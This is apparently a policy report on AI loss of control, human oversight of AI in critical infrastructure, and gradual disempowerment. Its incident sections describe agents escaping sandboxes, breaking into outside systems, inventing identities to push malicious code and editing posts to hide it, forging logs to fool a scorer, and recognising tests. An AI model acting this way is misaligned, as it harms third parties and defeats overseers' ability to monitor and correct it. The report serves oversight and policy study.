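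Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned towards whatever conclusion let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The first account, from July, had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. An analyst who assumes that operators control their AI systems would easily accept that account, because it requires only a misconfigured network, not misalignment.

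The July review had also missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found out only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million records revealed nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to access paid data. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says that they had minimal impact and that it notified each agency.

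### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. Its test deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs for Mythos 5, which makes it possible to compare the models:

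| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

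AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume.

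Both the AISI and the OpenAI incidents involved hard or impossible tasks. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt left the agent with no legitimate solution that it could see. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

Training that rewards cheating is another likely cause. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model tended to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly.

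AISI had earlier found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on hacking tests. But The Decoder reports that AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Training methods made more difference. This is some evidence against assuming that high capability and poor control always go together, as the 2026 UK scenarios nearly do.

### When no person is behind the act

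Governments usually deal with a hostile act by finding out who did it, deterring others from trying, holding someone liable, or negotiating. Each of these methods assumes a person or an organisation with intentions.

Investigators who trace an attack normally expect whoever is responsible to know about it. The Hugging Face breach was traced to a company that learned of its own involvement only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A government investigating such a case might accuse the company, or the country it is based in, of an attack that nobody there had ordered. If the government asked, the company would sincerely but wrongly deny involvement.

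In 2025, the American research institute RAND published an exercise called *Robot Insurgency*, in which people playing senior US national security officials had to respond to large cyberattacks that turned out to come from AI systems outside anyone's control. The players had no quick way to tell whether a state, a criminal group or an AI was responsible, and the right response depended heavily on the answer.

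Deterrence works by threatening something the other side wants to keep. A prison sentence can't deter an agent whose run will end in a few hours whatever it does. Threats can still deter developers, and agents do change their behaviour in response to the information, instructions and software they are given. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT uses. Training and instructions seem to provide some of the restraint that the threat of punishment provides for people.

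Hacking is generally a crime only if somebody meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic did. The victims could still argue that a company had been negligent, but a court might have to divide the blame between Anthropic, which ran the models, and Irregular, which built the test. The Record lists liability among the questions the incidents raise. A legislature could avoid the question of intent by making developers liable for whatever their agents do, as keepers of dangerous animals often are, but that would work only where someone can identify the developer.

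Negotiation requires a party that can make and keep a promise. The agents in the OpenAI incident developed conventions for holding back and for vetoing a plan, but some ignored other agents' requests to pause. Nobody could have called off all 700 agents. The agents were also trying to find out how OpenAI's scorer worked, which Hugging Face could not have told them.

Turning off the machines did work, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each controlled the runs involved and could end them. That would not be possible if an agent were running on computers its developer could not reach, as the rogue systems in Open Frontier do.

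### What the incidents leave open

None of these agents achieved lasting independence. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out of its test, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents also showed no sign of hostility towards people. They did harm because they were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own cases.

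The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the models' conduct in the AISI cases "genie behavior" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026), which suggests a wish that comes true in a way the wisher never wanted. A sceptic could use the comparison to argue that the models were perhaps tools that people had set up badly, since the testers told them to hack, removed the filters and, in two of the three organisations, left the internet connected. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned at the end of July that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, although it added that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

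The sceptics are right about the aims and that these conditions differ from ordinary use. Their argument is weaker against the OpenAI case, where the sandbox was closed and the agents found their own way out. Their argument also matters less to the victims, because Hugging Face had to investigate stolen credentials and compromised servers just as it would have if criminals had done it. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is misaligned by the definition used here, because its developer never intended that aim.

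Whether AI systems conceal their misbehaviour is harder to judge. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the incidents it studied. But the OpenAI agents did a good deal of research into forging the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some forgery, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the forgeries did not prevent people from reconstructing the attack. Rein writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and leave plenty of evidence in logs and in their reasoning.

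How severe an incident must be to count as loss of control depends partly on the definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed three degrees based on how much harm an event does and how long it lasts: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The summer's incidents look like deviations, because they lasted days, did limited damage and ended when people intervened or the runs finished. They also don't meet the stricter definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

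A planner can therefore keep the strict form in the scenarios as a possibility and treat the mildest degree as something that has already happened. In the earlier arithmetic, p is no longer in dispute for small failures of operator control, but it remains unknown for catastrophic failures, which may account for most of the expected loss.

### Tests that the models recognise

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. In November, Anthropic also rated the risk from its next model, Mythos 5.2, as "low".

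*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox than Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

A figure like 3.1% is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. AISI examined a version of it before release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The model might have behaved well without that suspicion, so the low rate isn't necessarily misleading, but it can't establish how the model would behave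 outside a test.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. The latter two acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether they would have done the same on the real internet.

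Testers can respond to the problem in two ways, but both have limits. They can examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access. Or they can rely less on tests and monitor models in use, often with another AI system that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's testing that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real.

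### Reporting, emergency plans and outside scrutiny

Several of the defences that worked in July would also have worked against a human attacker. A maintainer refused the malicious code, PyPI automatically removed the package, and an alert flagged the Tor traffic. A government that assumes operators control their AI systems still has good reason to pay for this kind of security. It has much less reason to require a company to report what its own models did unprompted, prepare to stop them, or let outsiders investigate why they did it.

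Incident reporting is patchy. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry that depends on Anthropic having disclosed the breaches. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether the law would have required a report. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

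Such deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour rule would not have shortened the roughly seven months Anthropic took to discover the January break-in. A duty to search the records, or to monitor tests as they run, would have led to earlier discovery.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt that the law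 covers them. These systems did harm before anyone had released them for use, and the main model in OpenAI's case was never meant for release. That weakens the case for a research exemption, which makes sense if an AI system can do harm only once somebody uses it.

Emergency planning has advanced mostly inside the organisations concerned. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, its staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has a system that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, check that each task has a solution and state plainly what is out of bounds. These plans cover an organisation's own machines, but the players in RAND's exercise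 faced systems that were already loose, and nobody had agreed in advance who would disconnect what.

Outside evaluators already have some access, on terms that the companies set. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, a restriction that Fortune (2026) also highlighted. Those dates excluded the first message board in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text, though the investigators say that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR has since agreed with Anthropic on an eight-week investigation that includes access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

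Independent audits are about to become more common. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own procedures would have found little wrong with a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. The auditor would have had to read what the agents were writing to each other to find the message board.

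## Oversight failures in critical infrastructure

An AI system can cause serious damage without escaping containment or having aims of its own. For example, if a model badly misforecasts electricity demand on an unusual day and the engineer on shift accepts the forecast, effective oversight has failed.

An oversight failure has four steps: an AI system proposes or takes an action, a person reviews it, the person misses an error, and the damage spreads from the first machine affected to whatever depends on it. The last step matters most in critical infrastructure, the services the rest of society relies on, such as electricity, water, payments, hospitals and telephone networks.

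### Where AI already works

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes how AI fits into power plants, waterworks and similar sites. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced it with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

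Small models already run on some controllers next to the equipment, where they spot anomalies or balance loads. In the control room, models look for early signs of faults, predict when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models and agents work mostly on the business side, often with data exported from the plant. CISA lists established and potential uses together and does not count how many utilities have adopted each.

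In power and water systems, AI mostly advises the people who run them. It also advises doctors, for example by suggesting what a tissue sample shows. Banks and telecoms companies let software act before anyone has checked its decision, so a fraud filter can block a payment and a network can reroute traffic without prior review.

The best-documented outage involving an AI agent is the Kiro case at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Neither case involved a power grid or a waterworks, but many essential services now rent their computers from cloud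 providers.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before modern AI, engineers knew that machines are hard to supervise. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied process plants, where a computer runs normal operations and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part.

An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system is badly prepared. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time, and probably faces an unusual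 fault that demands more skill than normal running.

Watching for rare faults is hard. According to experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but found that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

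Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It also found a new one in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures, which can make systems less dependable.

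### How well people supervise AI

Recent experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

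These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers at a real plant might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace most approval requests with an automated check. Outside the experiment, its users approve 97% of requests, but this is weaker evidence of inattention because most requests are probably harmless.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories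 such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60% of the overreaching actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests they received.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests because of fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust in the system. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

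Reviewers often cannot see what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain the command's effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The analysis covered only cases where something went wrong, so it does not measure how often review fails.

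Time and skill both matter when an error is well hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few of these failures. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

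In a one-day experiment, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If supervising AI slowly erodes people's skill at the work itself, catch rates should fall over the years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this happens, but the experiment was too short to confirm it.

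A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second figure is based on only 11 defects.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose an AI system takes N actions a day, gets a share e of them wrong, and has reviewers who catch a share c of the errors. The number of errors that get through each day is

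N × e × (1 − c)

If the system takes 10,000 actions a day with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes 10 errors a day. The table shows how many errors go uncaught at different catch rates, and how many go uncaught if the number of actions increases tenfold.

| Actions a day | Errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
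| 100,000 | 100 | 9% | 91 |

The team in the last row can properly examine only 10,000 actions, a tenth of the work. It finds 9 of the 10 errors in that tenth and none in the rest.

Even in the first row, a single reviewer would have only 2.9 seconds per action in an eight-hour shift. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 83 hours, or more than ten shifts. A company that automates a task to save labour is unlikely to hire that many reviewers.

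Reviewers can miss more errors after a system becomes more reliable. Suppose the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and the company responds by increasing the system's workload from 10,000 to 100,000 actions a day. The system still makes 10 errors a day, but errors now occur once in every 10,000 actions instead of once in every 1,000. If the reviewers become less attentive and their catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, they miss five errors a day instead of one. The rate of missed errors per action still halves, so whether this counts as progress depends on how much harm one missed error can do.

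One remedy is to have software choose which actions people review. Suppose an automated check sends a reviewer the riskiest 100 of 10,000 actions, and these include 8 of the 10 errors. The reviewer has almost five minutes for each action. At a catch rate of 90%, the reviewer misses 0.8 errors on average. Adding the 2 that the check missed brings the total to 2.8. That is more than a perfectly patient reviewer of all 10,000 actions would miss, but fewer than a reviewer who skimmed them would.

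Most missed errors do little harm, but the dangerous ones set off further failures before anyone notices. Automation can make this more likely. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system may hide a fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that tighter links between automated actions raise the risk of cascading failures.

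### Ten utilities, one model

Simultaneous failures become more likely when several companies buy the same AI system. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure caused by their AI model. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more utilities fail in the same year is about 0.01%. If all ten rely on one model and the fault lies in that model, they fail together, and the chance is 1%, almost 90 times as high.

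The expected number of failures among the ten utilities is 0.1 a year whether they fail independently or together, so a utility that studies only its own risk sees no difference. The difference matters to the region because a utility in trouble normally borrows crews, spare parts or electricity from its neighbours, which cannot help if they have failed too. Even if only a tenth of the risk comes from shared faults, the chance of all ten failing together is about one in a thousand a year, compared with practically zero if failures were independent.

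A failure of this kind has already happened without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day because these otherwise largely unrelated organisations shared a supplier.

Splitting ten utilities that share one AI model evenly between two independent models lowers the chance that all ten fail at once from 1% to 0.01%. It also roughly doubles the chance that at least five fail, to about 2%, and costs more to maintain. A regulator who chose this arrangement would have to accept more frequent regional failures in exchange for a lower risk of a general one. Two models trained on similar data might also share faults, which would raise the chance of all ten failing above 0.01%.

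A human reviewer and an automated check can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human reviewers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If the two layers had failed independently, the reviewers would have caught about 16. Adding them to the automated check raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

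### Guidance and law

CISA's guidance addresses many of these weaknesses. It advises plant owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, and to decide in advance when a plant will return to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features and require suppliers to report signs that a product can give improper advice. The guidance also states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

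CISA's advice is voluntary. It is also addressed to each owner separately, so ten utilities could all follow it and still choose the same supplier. CISA recommends tracking how effective the AI is, but it does not set a minimum share of the AI's errors that human supervisors should catch.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but knowing about the bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on AI providers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias.

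The duty does not yet apply to critical infrastructure. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed it, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. The new start date for this group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

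Policy documents often address oversight by stating that a human will remain in the loop. GO-Science defines the phrase as using AI in a way that keeps people's "meaningful oversight or decision making authority". But a person can have that authority without meaningful oversight. For example, a clerk who must approve 10,000 actions a day may be authorised to stop any of them, but cannot meaningfully oversee them.

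An analysis that treats the phrase as a guarantee in effect sets c to 100%. The formula then gives zero missed errors however many actions the system takes, so any spending to catch more errors or limit the damage looks wasteful. This is the same mistake as setting the probability of lost control to zero, but here measurements already show that the assumption is false in several settings.

When analysts assume that AI will be controllable, staffing is the first thing they overlook, because one attentive person seems to be enough. Manual fallback also seems unnecessary, although it takes years to prepare. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or having them practise regularly on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

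Limits on autonomy depend on how quickly a process can fail. If it can fail within seconds, no reviewer can react in time, and Bainbridge argued that a reliable automatic response is then necessary. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. A planner who assumes that a human in the loop can intervene has no reason to check whether that person would have enough time.

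Diversifying suppliers and testing reviewers both make sense only if some errors get past review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, and so recommends such tests. An employer could insert known errors and count how many the staff catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 90%, the measured rate would usually fall between 84% and 96%. A simulator is a better place for these tests than a live system, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system that was made to fail more often to keep them alert.

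Oversight can fail even in scenarios where AI does what its operators intend. In Augmented Growth, people stay in the loop for most tasks, but many workers' skills deteriorate, and many struggle when their AI systems fail. In Transformation Economy, most users depend on systems from two US companies while businesses rush AI into payment systems. GO-Science says this could make cyberattacks more damaging, but an ordinary software fault could spread through the same connections. A planner who assumes that operators control AI would still consider both scenarios, but could overlook the danger by taking oversight for granted.

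### When automation is safer

Automation often makes accidents rarer. Commercial flying became far safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. Poor human supervision matters less if the machine makes few mistakes, and people also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. If staff got 0.5% of 10,000 daily actions wrong, they would make 50 errors a day, five times as many as the AI system in the example would make unsupervised.

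Software may also supervise better than people. Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands and is not subject to fatigue. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. In Yan's study, however, an automated reviewer let through about 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people who judged each action did.

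Experts doing their usual work seem less prone to automation bias than experiments with paid testers suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. All four studies without the bias involved experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine with it used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists and found that AI generally improved their performance, with automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first impression, even when the suggestions were correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public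 and found rates of automation bias below 10% in both groups.

These results weaken the claim that people will approve almost anything. But a pathologist who examines one slide at a time has a very different job from an operator who watches a system that has been right for months. Bengio and colleagues note that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The 7% also measures how often experts gave in to bad advice, whereas Anthropic's 13.6% measures how many dangerous actions were caught.

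A lower accident rate can also hide a more severe worst case. Suppose automation prevents 40 small errors a day that cost 1,000 pounds each, which saves 14.6 million pounds a year. If it also adds a 1% yearly chance of a blackout costing 2 billion pounds, the expected loss is 20 million pounds a year and the change isn't worth making. If the added chance is 0.5%, the expected loss falls to 10 million pounds and the change is worth making.

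Accident records can show how adopting AI affects common failures. Regulators could compare similar plants that adopt AI at different times, counting accidents and near misses per hour of operation and recording their severity. These records provide much less evidence about rare failures. Even if no failures occur, it takes about 300 years of operation to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. Ten plants could provide that much evidence in 30 years if their failures were independent, but if they all used the same model, they would provide only 30 years of evidence about faults in that model.

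Simulators offer a quick way to test human oversight of AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either narrow experiments on artificial tasks or conceptual argument. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) came closer to a real control room by using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups, one of which had AI support. A more decisive trial would use professional operators, give them weeks of correct AI advice before the AI's first serious error, and later switch the AI off. If the operators still caught most of the errors and could run the plant by hand, the case for extra staff and drills would be much weaker.

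## Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence without any AI system making a mistake for somebody to find, because employers, governments and audiences come to need them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if AI never makes a sudden jump in ability and AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

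### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions do much of what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. An economy needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so both have to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

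"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that institutions have been unjust. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to commit genocide. But those governments still relied on people, which left people some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

If AI replaces human work, institutions stop depending on people. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike has no force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott has little effect when the boycotters have little to spend. Institutions drift away from what people want, and AI makes them better at pursuing any harmful aims they already reward. Losing influence over one institution weakens people's influence over others. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves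 alive.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the two figures overlap because people spend what they earn. People in this economy mostly produce things for other people. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted the money, and the buyer earned that money mainly by doing useful work too.

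Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including the ones displaced workers would move to. Firms that insist on close human supervision would lose business to firms that don't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few such obligations for AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

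Culture, in the broad sense of beliefs, values and art, has always needed people to pass it on. Recipes and crafts spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. The damage from harmful ideologies was limited because they died out with the communities they ruined. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so ideas may increasingly spread because they suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a cultural pattern can pass from one AI system to another.

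States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments become less responsive to citizens when they depend less on taxing them. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and governments have to fear revolt. AI could generate company profits for states to tax, replace many soldiers and officials, and help the police stop protests before they grow.

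In each of these areas, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people have less influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, where they also lose the means to live well.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but AI systems make more of the decisions and command more of the resources | AI outbids people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
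| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche while AI makes and selects most of what people see | People no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | The state treats people as a nuisance to manage, under laws they cannot understand |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

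### How the loss spreads

These systems might correct one another, as when the state regulates companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same, and the profits would pay for more lobbying.

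Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states compete for military and economic advantage, and some people want less stigma around romantic relationships with AI. Their reasons are understandable, but each group makes it a little harder to keep people in their old roles.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a related danger, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, to build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Planners could watch for this by counting harms. Gradual disempowerment is harder to see, because crime might fall and public services improve while people lose influence.

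### When every AI system does its job

Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft a regulation. Companies use AI to write their responses to the public consultation, another AI system summarises thousands of letters from citizens, and the minister approves the final text. The operators still control their AI systems, as they do when AI writes and sifts job applications. Oversight may be working too, since there may be no error to catch. But if most laws are made this way, the public gradually loses influence over what they contain.

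Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because society can drift away from human interests even while each system successfully pursues the goals it was given. A planner who assumes operator control can therefore rule out rogue AI but not gradual disempowerment. To rule out both, the planner must also assume collective control, meaning that voters, workers, owners or parliaments will always be able to take decisions back.

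In the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems generally work as intended. Agents carry out whole projects, and people keep the final say on major strategic decisions but override the AI less and less. In its outlook to 2040, GO-Science expects people to become increasingly disempowered as they delegate more key decisions, "even if systems remain secure".

A falling override rate is ambiguous evidence. If an AI system's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, people should override it less often. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether they examined each decision and agreed, or stopped forming opinions of their own. A planner who takes collective control for granted will probably assume that the system has earned people's trust.

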